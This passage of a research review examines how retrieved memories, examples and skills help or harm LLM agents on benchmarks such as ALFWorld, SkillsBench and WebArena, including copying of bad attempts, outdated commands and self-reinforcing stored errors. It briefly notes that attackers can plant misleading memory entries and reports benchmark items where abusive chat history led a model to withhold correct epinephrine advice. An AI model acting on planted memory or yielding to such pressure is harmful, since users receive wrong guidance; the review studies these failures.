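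They also argue that extra examples can hurt, citing the harder ScienceWorld tasks, where success with the matched database fell from 18.0 percent with one example to 15.4 percent with two and 13.0 percent with four. The 13.0 figure is doubtful. In the published results for four examples, the mismatched database beats the matched one on both groups of ScienceWorld tasks, while every other comparison for this model in that game favors the matched one. Ferraz and colleagues probably swapped two rows. Correcting the swap would change the 13.0 to 17.7, leaving no steady decline.

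A model's capacity for long prompts may limit how much it gains from additional examples. On ScienceWorld, a Qwen model trained for inputs of up to a million tokens scored 11.4 percent with one example and 23.5 percent with four, while the standard version stayed at about 12 percent. The two models also differ in their training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prompt capacity.

An agent can search once at the start or again at every step. Repeating the search lets the examples follow the agent's progress, but the model must reread the whole prompt each time. With four examples from the combined database, searching at every step raised Ministral's success rate on the easier ALFWorld tasks from 63.5 to 70.6 percent and lowered it on the harder ones from 65.0 to 55.7 percent. Over all tasks, the two methods tied.

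Ferraz and colleagues attribute the losses to "context churn": the agent's past actions stay in the prompt, but the examples that prompted them disappear, so the prompt no longer shows why the agent took those actions. Repeating the search may also have retrieved worse examples. A single search compares task descriptions, whereas the repeated search compares the run so far with whole stored runs, and the early steps of heating a potato look much like those of putting a potato on a shelf. This would explain why success on the harder tasks fell with the combined database but rose slightly, from 62.8 to 65.6 percent, with the matched one.

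### Forward transfer

A database usually grows over time, so entries for a new type of task join older entries for different ones. Hu, Long and Wang (2026), in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, measure how the older entries affect the newer task. Their agent attempts 200 tasks of type $A$, stores each attempt, and then does the same with 200 tasks of type $B$. Forward transfer is the resulting difference on 100 test tasks of type $B$:

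$$\text{forward transfer}=\text{Acc}_B(A\to B)-\text{Acc}_B(B)$$

$\text{Acc}_B(A\to B)$ is the success rate on $B$ of an agent that stored $A$ and then $B$, and $\text{Acc}_B(B)$ is the rate of an agent that stored only $B$. If the first rate minus the second is negative, the older entries from $A$ lowered the agent's success rate on $B$.

In ALFWorld, type $A$ was "put X in Y" and type $B$ was "put a clean X in Y", which is worded almost identically but also requires a trip to the sink. The other environment was BabyAI, a grid world of rooms and doors, where the agent first learned to go to objects, pick them up and open doors, and then to find an object that might be several rooms away. The model, Qwen-Plus, stayed frozen. One version of the agent stored raw trajectories, and the other had the model extract about three general lessons from each attempt, such as checking countertops and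 tables first because portable objects are usually there. The agent retrieved one entry per task, and the figures are averages over two runs.

| Environment | Content of entries | No memory (%) | Stored $B$ only (%) | Stored $A$, then $B$ (%) | Forward transfer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Raw trajectories | 54 | 80.5 | 71.0 | −9.5 |
| ALFWorld | Lessons | 54 | 65.5 | 72.0 | +6.5 |
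| BabyAI | Raw trajectories | 49 | 53.5 | 46.0 | −7.5 |
| BabyAI | Lessons | 49 | 46.0 | 55.0 | +9.0 |

The table supports a narrower claim than Hu and colleagues' conclusion that abstract lessons are safer to reuse across tasks. On ALFWorld, the two kinds of entry scored 71.0 and 72.0 percent after the switch, both far better than no memory. Lessons have positive transfer there mainly because they started 15 points behind raw trajectories when the agent had seen only cleaning tasks. On BabyAI, lessons finished 9 points ahead, and raw trajectories from both types of task did slightly worse than no memory. Full trajectories are probably the better choice for an agent that does one kind of work, and lessons look safer for a mixture, but the evidence is only one pair of tasks in each environment.

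In one ALFWorld run, a raw trajectory misled the agent. The task was "put a clean bowl in fridge", and the search returned a run in which the agent had put a bowl in the fridge without washing it. The agent found a bowl on the dining table, reasoned that a bowl on a clean surface was probably clean, put it straight in the fridge and failed. An agent with only cleaning runs in its database washed the bowl first, and so did the one that read lessons. The search counts shared words across the instruction and the opening description of the room combined, so the single word "clean" had little influence on the ranking.

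The harm fell mostly on tasks that the agent couldn't do unaided. Hu and colleagues divided the 100 ALFWorld test tasks into 54 that the agent completed without memory and 46 that it failed. Adding the older raw trajectories raised success on the 54 by 4.6 points (two to three tasks) and lowered it on the 46 by 26.1 points (12 tasks). On BabyAI, success fell by 2.0 points on the tasks the agent could already do and by 12.7 on the others. In the net gain formula, the older entries lowered $r$, the share of failures that retrieval rescues, and hardly affected $b$, the share of successes that it breaks. The agent can recover from a poor example on a task it can already do, but on other tasks it depends on the example for the missing step.

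Transfer from harder to easier tasks was less harmful. On ALFWorld, where the agent completed 95 percent of the simple placement tasks without memory, raw trajectories lowered the success rate by 0.5 points and lessons lowered it by 2.5. On BabyAI, raw trajectories raised it by 7.0 points and lessons by 7.5. An agent that copies a cleaning run when it only has to put a mug on a shelf washes the mug unnecessarily, but it still succeeds.

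### The size of an entry

Hu and colleagues also tested storing each lesson as its own entry, with a note on when to use it. On the ALFWorld cleaning tasks, after the switch from simple placement, the agent completed 53.0 percent with three separate lessons, no better than with an empty database, and 72.0 percent with the three lessons from a single run in one bundle. Hu and colleagues think that ALFWorld tasks need a coherent sequence of steps and that splitting the lessons breaks up that sequence. On BabyAI, where the lessons covered more varied situations, the older entries helped more as separate lessons, with forward transfer of +15.0 points, but the bundles gave a higher final success rate, 55.0 percent compared with 47.0.

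Separate lessons worked much better on ALFWorld when the agent searched every four steps, reaching 78.0 percent after the switch. In one run, when the agent had to clean an egg, the search returned advice that cleaning commands work only at a sink. A short lesson with a note about its use is easier to match to the current step than a whole trajectory, which may be why repeated searching helped here and not on the harder tasks of Ferraz and colleagues. On BabyAI, repeated searching made little difference after the switch (45.5 percent compared with 47.0). The agents in these tests also wrote their own lessons as they went, so the databases differed as well as the timing of the searches.

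HIPLAN (Li and colleagues) splits successful runs into milestones and stores each one with the actions that achieved it. The agent drafts a list of milestones from similar tasks at the start, then at every step looks up how earlier runs reached the current milestone. Li and colleagues argue that single actions depend too much on their context, while whole runs contain distracting detail. Storing milestones should help with new task types, because heating and cleaning tasks, for example, share the milestone of finding the object. However, the ALFWorld experiments did not test this, because they used the standard test split, where the database already covers every task type.

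### Moving to another domain

Memories from a different domain can still help if they are general enough. *Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang et al., 2026) tested a coding agent on six benchmarks, from programming puzzles to repairing large projects and replicating scientific results. For each benchmark, the database held only memories from the other five. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts passed. With GPT-5-mini, general insights raised the average share of tasks solved from 52.3 to 56.0 percent, and raw trajectories raised it to 53.4 percent. Those percentages imply 18 more solved tasks out of 491 with insights and five more with trajectories.

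Trajectories also lowered the score on two of the six benchmarks. The score fell by one task out of 12 on machine learning research, and from 31.5 to 27.0 percent, or four tasks, on command-line work in Terminal-Bench 2. Kim and colleagues found that the useful memories mostly described working habits, such as inspecting a program's structure before editing it and testing the result strictly, and rarely contained code. The domains are fairly similar, since every task involves writing code with the same kinds of tools.

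Results are mixed when memories are used on less similar tasks. *Use and Disuse* (2026) tested memories from household tasks in ALFWorld on science experiments in ScienceWorld, and memories from question answering on fact-checking. Only two of the memory methods improved performance in both tests, and the others showed mixed results, no change or losses. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) gave an agent the memory of another user whose tasks had little in common with its own. Once the agent could update that memory, it did about as well as if it had started with an empty one.

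*From Memory to Skills* (2026) reports more encouraging results. In all six domain pairs tested, an agent that started with memory and skills from one domain and kept learning in a second beat an agent that learned only in the second, by 2.6 to 5.1 points. The continued learning matters because it soon gives the agent entries from the new domain as well.

Some agents would do better without memory. *XferAgent* (2026) tested several ways of sharing experience between agents on GAIA, a set of varied questions for general assistants. With one of the paper's two models, the agent scored lower with every competing memory method than with no memory, although it did better with the paper's own method. On 274 ALFWorld tasks, the paper's agent completed 84.7 percent without memory and 88.7 percent with it. With a model that capable, a gap in the database lowers the ALFWorld success rate by only a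 few points.

### When the agent has to find its own skills

Skills raise the same problem on a larger scale, because even a huge public collection may lack the one a task needs. Liu and colleagues collected 34,198 public skills and tested three agents three times on each of 84 SkillsBench tasks, under increasingly realistic conditions. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Skills available to the agent | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
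|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-written, with an order to load them all | 55.4 | 38.5 | 41.2 |
| Expert-written, loaded if the agent chooses | 51.2 | 38.9 | 31.6 |
| Five from a search that includes the expert-written ones | 40.1 | 33.5 | 26.7 |
| Five from a search without the expert-written ones | 38.4 | 19.8 | 19.7 |
| None | 35.4 | 21.8 | 20.5 |

Claude's success rate fell 4 points when it could choose which skills to open, because it opened every expert-written skill in only 49 percent of its runs. Adding distractors to the folder, for a total of five skills, cut its success further, to 43.5 percent, even though the right skills were still there. *SkillCoach* (2026) also finds that distractors lower success for most agents, including newer models, when the right skills are present. Opening the right skill isn't enough, however. Kimi opened skills far more often than Claude, but ordering it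 to load them all did not improve its success. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, agents likewise sometimes opened a useful skill but used it only superficially.

In the most realistic condition, where nobody had written a skill for the task, Claude scored 3.0 points higher with skills than without, while Kimi and Qwen scored lower. Liu and colleagues infer that irrelevant skills mislead weaker models and that stronger ones ignore them. Consistent with this, Claude opened a skill in only 16 percent of these runs, compared with 38 percent for Kimi and 55 percent for Qwen. But with 252 runs per condition, Claude succeeded in only about eight more runs with skills, Kimi in about five fewer and Qwen in about two fewer. All three differences are small enough to be chance, so the safe conclusion is that general-purpose skills added almost nothing on these tasks.

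In *EconSkills* (2026), agents look up live economic data on the web with a library of 50 skills. The paper divides its tasks into 150 for which the library has a skill from the same task family and 210 for which it has none.

| Skills in the prompt | Tasks with a matching skill (%) | Tasks without one (%) | All 360 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0 | 16.7 | 28.1 |
| Five from a search | 48.0 | 14.3 | 28.3 |
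| All 50 | 18.0 | 6.7 | 11.4 |

With retrieval, the agent solved six more tasks where the library had a match and five fewer where it didn't. The net gain of one task alone would suggest that the skills did nothing. Loading the whole library more than halved the success rate, so a developer can't make up for poor matching by giving the agent everything. When the study offered a single skill and explicitly allowed the agent to ignore it, success on tasks without a match still fell from 16.7 to 11.4 percent. Withholding the skill when nothing in the library is close would protect the agent better, but this requires a search that can recognize a poor match.

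### Adapting skills to the task

An agent can also rewrite the skills it finds before using them. In one method that Liu and colleagues tested, the agent reads the task and the retrieved skills, attempts a solution, judges its own result without seeing the test program, and then writes new skills from the parts that seemed useful. When the collection included the expert-written skills, rewriting raised Claude's success rate from 40.1 to 48.2 percent, compared with 51.2 percent when those skills were in its folder. When the collection did not include them, Claude's success rate barely changed, going from 38.4 to 37.9 percent. Kimi's success rate fell from 33.5 to 26.7 percent after rewriting, even with the expert-written skills in the collection, perhaps because it misjudged which skills had been useful.

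Rewriting retrieved skills also helped on Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose 89 tasks were not designed with skills in mind. Claude completed 57.7 percent of the tasks without skills, 61.4 percent with retrieved skills and 65.5 percent after rewriting them. Kimi's rates were 46.6, 50.6 and 56.2 percent. Qwen gained nothing from the retrieved skills, but after rewriting them it scored 4.4 points above its baseline. In one case, Claude retrieved two skills that each covered part of a task on splitting a neural network's computation across several processors. It failed after reading only one, then combined the two into a new skill and passed.

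Liu and colleagues attribute the different results to how well the retrieved skills covered each task. They had GPT-5.4 rate the coverage from 1 to 5. For Claude, the average on SkillsBench was 4.01 when the collection included the expert-written skills and 3.49 when it didn't. On Terminal-Bench it was 4.02. Rewriting helped where coverage was high, and they argue that it can make better use of what the skills contain but can't add knowledge they lack. Public collections probably cover command-line work well because many programmers write skills for it, whereas few people have written one about flood statistics.

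Part of the gain may come from practice rather than skills, because an agent that rewrites the skills also gets a practice attempt at the task. Liu and colleagues didn't test a practice attempt without skills. On SkillsBench, practice alone seems to help little, since Claude gained nothing from the same procedure when the expert-written skills were missing. There is no such comparison for Terminal-Bench, so it's unclear how much of Claude's 4.1-point gain there came from better skills rather than practice.

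## How a relevant example can cause a failure

Retrieving a correct solution to a similar task can still make an agent fail. The agent may copy a command that no longer works, follow a procedure meant for the opposite goal, or stop looking for a better method. Developers can't easily catch these failures in advance, because the retrieved example looks like a good match.

### Copying the retrieved solution

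In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured experience following by comparing the similarity between the current task and a retrieved task with the similarity between the agent's output and the retrieved output. They did this for an agent that writes code to answer clinicians' questions about hospital records, one that plans a self-driving car's path, and one that classifies attacks on a network of connected devices.

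When the database stayed fixed, the retrieved tasks had low similarity to the current task, and the agents' outputs had low similarity to the stored outputs. Both similarities rose when the agents added their own completed tasks to the database. The pattern appeared with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Close matches helped the driving agent a great deal when the database held only good entries, but much less when it also held flawed ones.

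This correlation doesn't prove that the agents copied, because similar questions usually have similar right answers. Even an agent that ignored its examples would show some correlation. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, come closer to isolating copying, because they kept the task the same and changed only what the model saw. They gave Qwen-3.5-9B ten of its own earlier attempts at a programming problem and had it write 500 new solutions. They counted a solution as a replay if it had the same program structure as one of the ten attempts.

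| Added to the problem | Solutions that replay one of the attempts (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.3 |
| Ten earlier attempts | 34.3 |
| The attempts with their true test scores | 30.5 |
| The attempts, all labeled as failures | about 27 |
| The attempts with an instruction to try something different | about 30 |
| A written summary of what went wrong in them | about 12 |
| Attempts at a different problem | about 13 |

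Without seeing the earlier attempts, the model still wrote the same programs 16.3 percent of the time. Showing it the attempts doubled that rate, and the worst attempt gained more than the best. The share of solutions that repeated the worst attempt rose from 0.7 to 3.1 percent, while the share that repeated the best rose from 1.1 to 1.8 percent.

Kwon and colleagues also measured the pull of a single attempt $\tau$ in a set of attempts $M$ by removing it and comparing the model's probabilities:

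$$\Delta(\tau)=\log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid M)-\log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid M\setminus\{\tau\})$$

The difference averaged 0.416 per token for the worst attempt and 0.162 for the best. Seeing the worst attempt made each of its tokens about 1.5 times as probable on average, compared with about 1.2 times for the best. Adding the true scores lowered the worst attempt's value only to 0.360, and falsely labeling it as the best raised the value to 0.474. The scores therefore had some effect on the model, but a low score only slightly reduced the attempt's influence.

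The experiment shows an extreme case of copying because the examples were attempts at the same problem. Attempts at another problem caused no extra replay. An agent that retrieves examples from a database usually falls between these two cases. For example, Zhou and colleagues' phone agent wrote a plan that matched the steps of a stored task almost line for line.

Two remedies follow from these results. A developer can store a summary instead of the attempt itself. Summaries eliminated the replay, whereas labels and warnings hardly reduced it. A developer can also place the most trusted example last in the prompt, which takes no extra work. When the best attempt came last, the share of solutions that replayed it rose from 3.0 to 13.2 percent, while putting the worst one last had almost no effect. This ordering result comes from one model on short programs.

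Another remedy is to delete entries with a poor track record. Xiong and colleagues found that some entries repeatedly matched new tasks but led to outputs unlike the stored one, a problem they call misaligned experience replay. Some of these entries looked correct. Their program deletes an entry once it has served as an example a minimum number of times and the average result of those tasks is below a threshold. When the program compared each result with the known right answer, deletion raised accuracy from 38.9 to 42.7 percent on hospital records and from 63.3 to 67.7 percent on network attacks. When a language model judged the results instead, accuracy on network attacks fell from 60.7 to 53.1 percent, so the method depends on checking the results accurately.

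### Commands that have gone out of date

A stored procedure can stay correct while the wording of its commands changes. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how harmful this can be, using 252 successful ALFWorld runs from an earlier project, some of whose commands follow an older specification. For example, a stored run might end with "put mug 1 on shelf 1" when the game now accepts only "move mug 1 to shelf 1". The steps would still be in the right order, but an agent that copied the last line would get "Nothing happens" and never finish.

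The search retrieved the ten most similar runs for each of 134 test tasks. The table shows success rates for two sizes of Qwen2.5. MATE is Li and colleagues' proposed method.

| Retrieved material in the prompt | Average tokens | 14B (%) | 72B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 72.4 | 87.3 |
| Full trajectories | 15,401 | 20.1 | 69.4 |
| Full trajectories, cut short | 2,004 | 23.1 | 80.6 |
| Full trajectories, commands updated | 15,342 | 82.1 | 88.1 |
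| Updated trajectories, cut short | about 1,500 | 70.9 | 83.6 |
| MATE | 1,617 | 81.3 | 93.3 |
| MATE without updated commands | 1,619 | 51.5 | not reported |
| Bare list of commands | 290 | 79.1 | 91.8 |

Retrieving full successful trajectories reduced the number of tasks the smaller model completed from 97 to 27. Rewriting 19 of 877 lines to match the current wording raised its success rate to 82.1 percent, higher than its rate without retrieval. The prompt included a human-written example in every condition, but the ten retrieved trajectories probably had more influence than that example.

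Trajectory length can't be the main cause of failure for the smaller model. Shortening the trajectories to about an eighth of their length raised its success rate by only 3 points, while updating their commands raised it by 62 points with almost no change in length. Shortening the updated trajectories lowered the rate. For the larger model, shortening the original trajectories recovered 11 points, but the shorter excerpts probably also contained fewer outdated commands, so the gain can't be attributed to length alone.

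MATE is a program that edits the retrieved runs before the agent reads them, without another call to a language model.

1. It deletes the old instructions that came with each run.
2. It splits the run into records of a condition, an action and its effect.
3. It replaces each command that exactly matches a fixed list of old wordings.
4. It arranges the records in a form chosen for the kind of task.
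5. It adds a reminder of the current interface and cuts the result to a token limit.

Most of the benefit comes from the third step. A bare list of commands from the same runs did about as well as MATE, so recording conditions and effects has not been shown to help beyond supplying the commands. MATE's advantage over no retrieval is also modest, at 9 points with the smaller model, which is not significant at the 5 percent level, and 6 points with the larger one, which is.

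The same unedited trajectories also hurt GPT-5.4 mini. Its success rate fell from 78.4 to 59.7 percent because retrieval broke 38 of its 105 successes and rescued only 13 of its 29 failures. In the net-gain formula, that makes $r$ 45 percent and $b$ 36 percent. At those rates, the database would help only an agent that completes fewer than about 55 percent of tasks unaided. Li and colleagues don't report a run of this model with updated commands, so the outdated wording is a likely but untested cause of the loss.

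Full trajectories worked well when their format was current. When the examples came from runs the agent had recently collected itself, the 14B model completed 79.9 percent of the ALFWorld tasks with full trajectories and 76.9 percent with MATE. On 149 ScienceWorld tasks, full trajectories raised the model's success rate from 25.5 to 38.3 percent, and MATE did about as well.

On *TravelPlanner*, where a model must produce an itinerary that meets a budget and other requirements all at once, the larger model passed 0.3 percent of 1,000 cases without retrieval, 11.3 percent with full trajectories and 6.4 percent with MATE. Decisions far apart in a trip plan can affect each other, as when a hotel's price limits the money left for meals, and MATE's shorter form may lose these links.

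A developer who knows that an interface has changed should therefore update the commands in good runs and leave the rest of each run unchanged. Someone has to list the old and new wordings. MATE doesn't change any command not on the list, even if it no longer works.

### Similar wording, opposite goals

A similarity search can easily return the example "heat the tin until it melts" for the task "cool the tin until it solidifies", because the two share most of their words. *STRATA* (Zhu, Li et al., 2026) reports an extreme case from the game ScienceWorld. On tasks about finding a living thing, Hermes, an open-source agent framework with its own memory, averaged −100 points with one model and −80 with another, while a plain agent without memory solved them. According to the paper, Hermes retrieved an exact procedure for a similar task with the opposite goal and carried it out, which put it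 in a state with a negative score.

Their own system, STRATA, tries to prevent this in two ways. It labels each entry with tags for the application, the operation and the object, and it scores an entry by a weighted sum:

$$s=0.40\,s_{\text{content}}+0.25\,s_{\text{goal}}+0.30\,s_{\text{tags}}+0.05\,s_{\text{words}}$$

The content and goal terms are cosine similarities between embeddings. The tag term is the number of tags that the task and the entry share, divided by the number of distinct tags across both. The last term counts shared words. If no entry scores at least 0.35, the agent gets no examples.

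Tags reduce confusion but don't remove it. A task tagged "heat" and "tin" shares one of three distinct tags with an entry tagged "cool" and "tin", and the same fraction with an entry tagged "heat" and "lead". The tag term is therefore the same for both entries, although only the second involves heating, as the task does.

STRATA adds contrast links between entries with opposite operations. When the search returns an entry, the agent also receives the entries linked to it, with a prominent warning not to confuse them. Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of the links by removing them, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro. WebArena is a set of 812 tasks on realistic websites.

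| Version | ScienceWorld score | ALFWorld success (%) | WebArena success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 80.6 | 84.0 | 34.4 |
| STRATA without contrast links | 78.7 | 89.5 | 43.8 |
| STRATA with links placed by hand | 89.8 | 95.4 | 44.9 |
| STRATA with links placed by rule | 96.7 | 98.6 | 45.6 |

On ScienceWorld, STRATA without the links scored no better than an agent without memory. The links helped most in the two games, where heating and cooling are common, and little on websites, where few tasks have an opposite. That pattern supports the explanation, though the ScienceWorld test has only 23 tasks and scores varied a lot from run to run.

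However, the rule can't have fixed the case that motivates it, because it links only operations on a hand-written list of opposites. The list has two pairs, heat and cool, and create and delete, and neither covers finding a living thing. Zhu and colleagues also did not add the links to Hermes, so their results show that the links help STRATA, not that they would have prevented the −100. In a small test, the search supplied both the warning and the right procedure on all three trap tasks, but they note that success still depends on the model acting on the warning. All their results come from one family of models.

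Warnings worked better here than in the programming experiment, perhaps because STRATA's agent also gets a procedure for the right goal. A model that is only shown a failed attempt and told to avoid it has no correct procedure to follow.

### Exact steps or general advice

*Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) divides stored experience into raw traces, which an agent can replay directly, and condensed lessons such as abstract plans or rules of thumb. Zhu and colleagues argue that exact procedures are both more useful and more dangerous than abstract advice because an agent can execute them.

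Their results support only the claim about danger. Hermes scored far below the agent without memory on ScienceWorld and AppWorld, a set of tasks that use the programming interfaces of everyday apps. But ReasoningBank, which stores general strategies, beat Hermes on every benchmark with both models, so exact procedures were never the stronger choice in this comparison. That may be because Hermes is a weak system. Hu and colleagues provide better evidence for the strength of exact steps. Their agent did much better with raw trajectories than with lessons when the database held only tasks of the right type.

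Kim and colleagues found that useful memories helped coding agents far more through general working habits than through exact solutions. Reusing a particular algorithm explained only 5.5 percent of the gains. Advice about habits is also hard to misapply.

Condensed runs can still mislead an agent, though. In the ALFWorld test with outdated commands, the smaller Qwen model had a success rate of 68.7 percent with Agent Workflow Memory, which turns successful runs into reusable workflows. That was close to the model's rate without retrieval. With ExpeL, which distills experience into rules, its success rate was 15.7 percent, lower than with the raw trajectories.

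### Correct examples that narrow the search

A valid example can also stop a model from considering other methods. *MemTrapBench* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. In its stored history, the model had made 24 from 6, 8, 6 and 8 with basic arithmetic: (6 × 8) / (8 − 6). It was then given 0, 2, 2 and 8, which require a factorial: 8 × ((2 + 2) − 0!) = 24, since 0! equals 1. The model found this solution without the history, but when it had the history it answered (8 × (2 + 2)) − 0, which is 32.

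The benchmark has 1,050 such items, each a conversation of 18 to 40 turns followed by a question that a model can answer without the conversation. Another language model grades the answers for correctness, format, relevance and efficiency. The table shows the scores of Gemini 3 Flash with no history, with the whole conversation in the prompt, and with EverMemOS, the memory system that scored highest with this model.

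| What the history contains | No history | Whole conversation | EverMemOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A method that worked before but doesn't fit the new case | 71.0 | 44.4 | 54.2 |
| A rule that applied only to the previous task | 87.1 | 47.0 | 74.7 |
| Harsh criticism of advice that is now correct | 86.7 | 69.4 | 86.1 |
| A false premise about safety | 95.9 | 81.9 | 69.7 |
| Average | 85.2 | 60.7 | 71.2 |

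All five ways of supplying the history lowered the average for both Gemini and a Qwen3 model. The fourth type involves false information, but the other three use material that was valid in its original setting.

Wang and colleagues built matching conversations without the trap to check that the extra text was not causing the errors. In one item, a user mentions a child with a rare condition that makes epinephrine dangerous, then asks about a healthy child in anaphylactic shock. The model correctly recommended epinephrine. When the history also showed the user abusing the model for recommending the drug for the first child, the model did not recommend it for the second. Across items of this type, 66.4 percent of answers were correct with the abuse and 91.1 percent without it.

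On a subset of the items about leftover rules, the score was 92.3 without history, 94.4 with a harmless history and 31.1 with the trap. Keeping only a quarter of the conversation raised the score with the trap only to 36.0.

These numbers show that the effect exists, but we can't estimate from them how often it occurs, because the designers wrote every item so that the history would mislead. The items are also chat questions, whereas an agent acting in an environment can sometimes see that its answer was wrong and try another.

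As a remedy, Wang and colleagues add a prompt, AdaptiveMem, which warns the model that memory can hurt and lists four risks. It raised scores by 11 to 15 points with Gemini and by 3 to 4 points with Qwen, and it did not lower scores on an ordinary memory test. One listed risk, "Task Boundary", is also the name of one of the benchmark's four categories, so the prompt may be tailored to this benchmark and help less elsewhere.

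### Advice that fits the website but not the task

Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026), in *The Compliance Trap*, tested a similar problem with web-browsing agents. They wrote short notes that referred to real buttons and menus on the right website but recommended the wrong action for the task, and kept the note for each task in the prompt at every step. A language model then judged whether the agent's first action followed the note. The table covers about 70 to 77 WebArena tasks per model, and its last two columns include only the tasks on which the agent followed the note.

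| Model | Followed the note (%) | Success on those tasks without the note (%) | Success with the note (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 63 | 23.4 | 21.3 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 63 | 38.1 | 30.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69 | 26.4 | 17.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72 | 46.3 | 27.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 66 | 49.0 | 23.5 |

The agents followed the wrong note about two-thirds of the time, regardless of the model's strength. Success rates fell more for stronger models because they had more successes to lose. Only the drops for Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-27B are large enough to rule out chance, but all four models tested on a second set of 231 browser tasks showed clear losses. (This set is also named MemTrapBench, but it is unrelated to the chat benchmark.) Notes about a different task on the same website changed success by less than 3 points, so extra text alone did little harm.

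Agents given a wrong note rarely recovered. With the two Qwen models, agents that departed from the path they had taken without memory returned to it in 7 to 15 percent of cases when the note was wrong and in 27 to 42 percent when it was helpful. The wrong note was equally harmful whether it appeared in the agent's standing instructions or below each view of the page.

With Qwen3.5-27B, telling the agent to verify the note before acting reduced the damage from wrong notes by 17.2 points, but it also reduced the benefit of helpful notes by 11.0 points. Chen and colleagues found that it worked better to attempt the task without memory and retry with a helpful note only after a failure. On 77 WebArena tasks, Qwen3.5-27B completed 31 without notes, 32 with a helpful note on every task, and 39 with this retry policy.

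Those counts imply that the helpful notes turned eight failures into successes and seven successes into failures. Chen and colleagues selected the 77 tasks because memory could change their outcome, so new failures would probably be rarer on ordinary tasks. Showing the agent an example only when it retries after a failure removes the term $s\,b$ from the net-gain formula, since the agent never sees an example on a task it can already do. But this policy requires a reliable signal that the first attempt failed, which a benchmark provides. The agent must also be able to start again, which may not be possible after it has sent an email or bought something.

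### Valid lessons in the wrong place

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, studied 355 cases where an agent failed with memory on a task it had solved three times out of three without it. The cases cover five memory methods, all of which store lessons from past runs. A language model compared each failed run with a successful one and classified the cause of the failure.

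| Cause of the failure | Failures |
|---|---|
| The lesson was wrong | 70 |
| The lesson was valid but did not apply to this task | 41 |
| The lesson was valid but the agent misused it | 45 |
| The agent followed one lesson and missed a better one | 28 |
| No visible link to memory | 171 |

Valid lessons that the agent misapplied or misused caused 86 of the failures, more than wrong lessons did. Nearly half of the failures had no visible link to memory, and some of those happened by chance. When Lee and colleagues ran the agent again without memory, it failed 9.7 percent of the tasks it had usually solved before. The 36 percent breakage rate with GPT-5.4 mini on ALFWorld is far above that, but a rate of 5 or 10 percent could be chance.

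To prevent such failures, WikiTrace links each lesson to the run it came from. The agent reads all the lessons at the start, and the prompt tells it to open the original run when a lesson lacks detail, comes from a failed run or contradicts another lesson, or when an action fails. In one ALFWorld example, a lesson from ExpeL stated that the lamp task ends once the object is beside the lit lamp. An agent that followed this lesson failed a task it could do without it, even though the original run contradicted the lesson.

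Over eight test sets with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the agent averaged 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 when it could also open the original runs. With the lessons alone, it failed 6.5 percent of the tasks it usually solved. With access to the runs as well, it failed 4.5 percent. It failed a larger share in the rerun without memory. Adding access to the runs was accompanied by a drop in failures due to wrong or inapplicable lessons, from 26 to 13, but failures due to misuse of a valid lesson rose from 2 to 6.

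## Databases that agents write for themselves

Because human demonstrations are costly, many developers let the agent fill the database with its own attempts. The agent repeats four steps.

1. It retrieves similar entries and attempts the task.
2. A judge decides whether the attempt was good. The judge may be the environment, a person or a language model, often the same model that made the attempt.
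3. If the judge accepts the attempt, a program stores it, either as a raw trajectory or as a lesson that a model draws from it.
4. The agent retrieves the new entry on later tasks that resemble it.

### How one stored error leads to others

Suppose an agent that answers questions about hospital records calculates the length of a stay from the wrong date, and the judge accepts the answer into the database. Through experience following, the agent is likely to repeat the mistake on similar questions, and each repetition can enter the database too.

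A simple formula shows when this gets out of hand. Let $m$ be the number of later tasks that retrieve a wrong entry, $c$ the share of those tasks on which the agent copies the error, and $f$ the share of wrong results that the judge accepts. Each stored error then leads on average to

$$R = m\,c\,f$$

new stored errors. They multiply if $R$ is above 1 and die out if it is below. With invented values of 5 tasks, 40 percent copying and a judge that accepts 60 percent of wrong results, $R$ is 1.2. A judge that accepts only 20 percent brings it down to 0.4, so a filter can stop the spread without catching every error.

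Errors can also spread through lessons. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a cycle in which a wrong rule steers the agent during a task and the program stores the run. A model later draws a new rule from that run that contains the old error, even if someone has deleted the original rule. The evidence for this cycle is a statistical association between earlier and later rules, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. Nakayashiki notes in *Lessons from Luck* (2026) that attackers can also plant misleading entries.

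### Four storage policies

Xiong and colleagues compared four storage policies on their three agents, all running GPT-4o-mini. The medical-records agent answered 2,392 questions, the driving agent planned a path in 2,000 traffic scenes, and the network agent classified 1,200 samples of network traffic. Each agent's database began with 100 to 180 entries. The fixed policy never changed the database. The other three added every attempt, only the attempts that a language model approved, or only those that matched the known right answer, which stands in for review by a careful human.

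| Policy | Medical records (%) | Entries at the end | Driving (%) | Entries at the end | Network attacks (%) | Entries at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 16.9 | 100 | 40.5 | 180 | 60.3 | 100 |
| Store all | 13.0 | 2,411 | 32.5 | 2,125 | 60.0 | 1,300 |
| Filter by model | 31.4 | 1,881 | 37.0 | 1,161 | 60.7 | 1,083 |
| Filter by true outcome | 38.9 | 1,012 | 50.9 | 1,178 | 63.3 | 860 |

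Two agents did worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing, and the third did the same either way. All three did best with the true-outcome filter.

The database sizes show how weak the model filter was. On medical records, the "judge" was the agent's own signal that it had finished. It accepted 1,781 attempts, but the agent answered only about 750 questions correctly, so at least 58 percent of the new entries were wrong. Accuracy was still nearly double that with the fixed database. On driving, a weak filter hurt performance, probably because the starting entries were true paths and the agent's own paths were worse.

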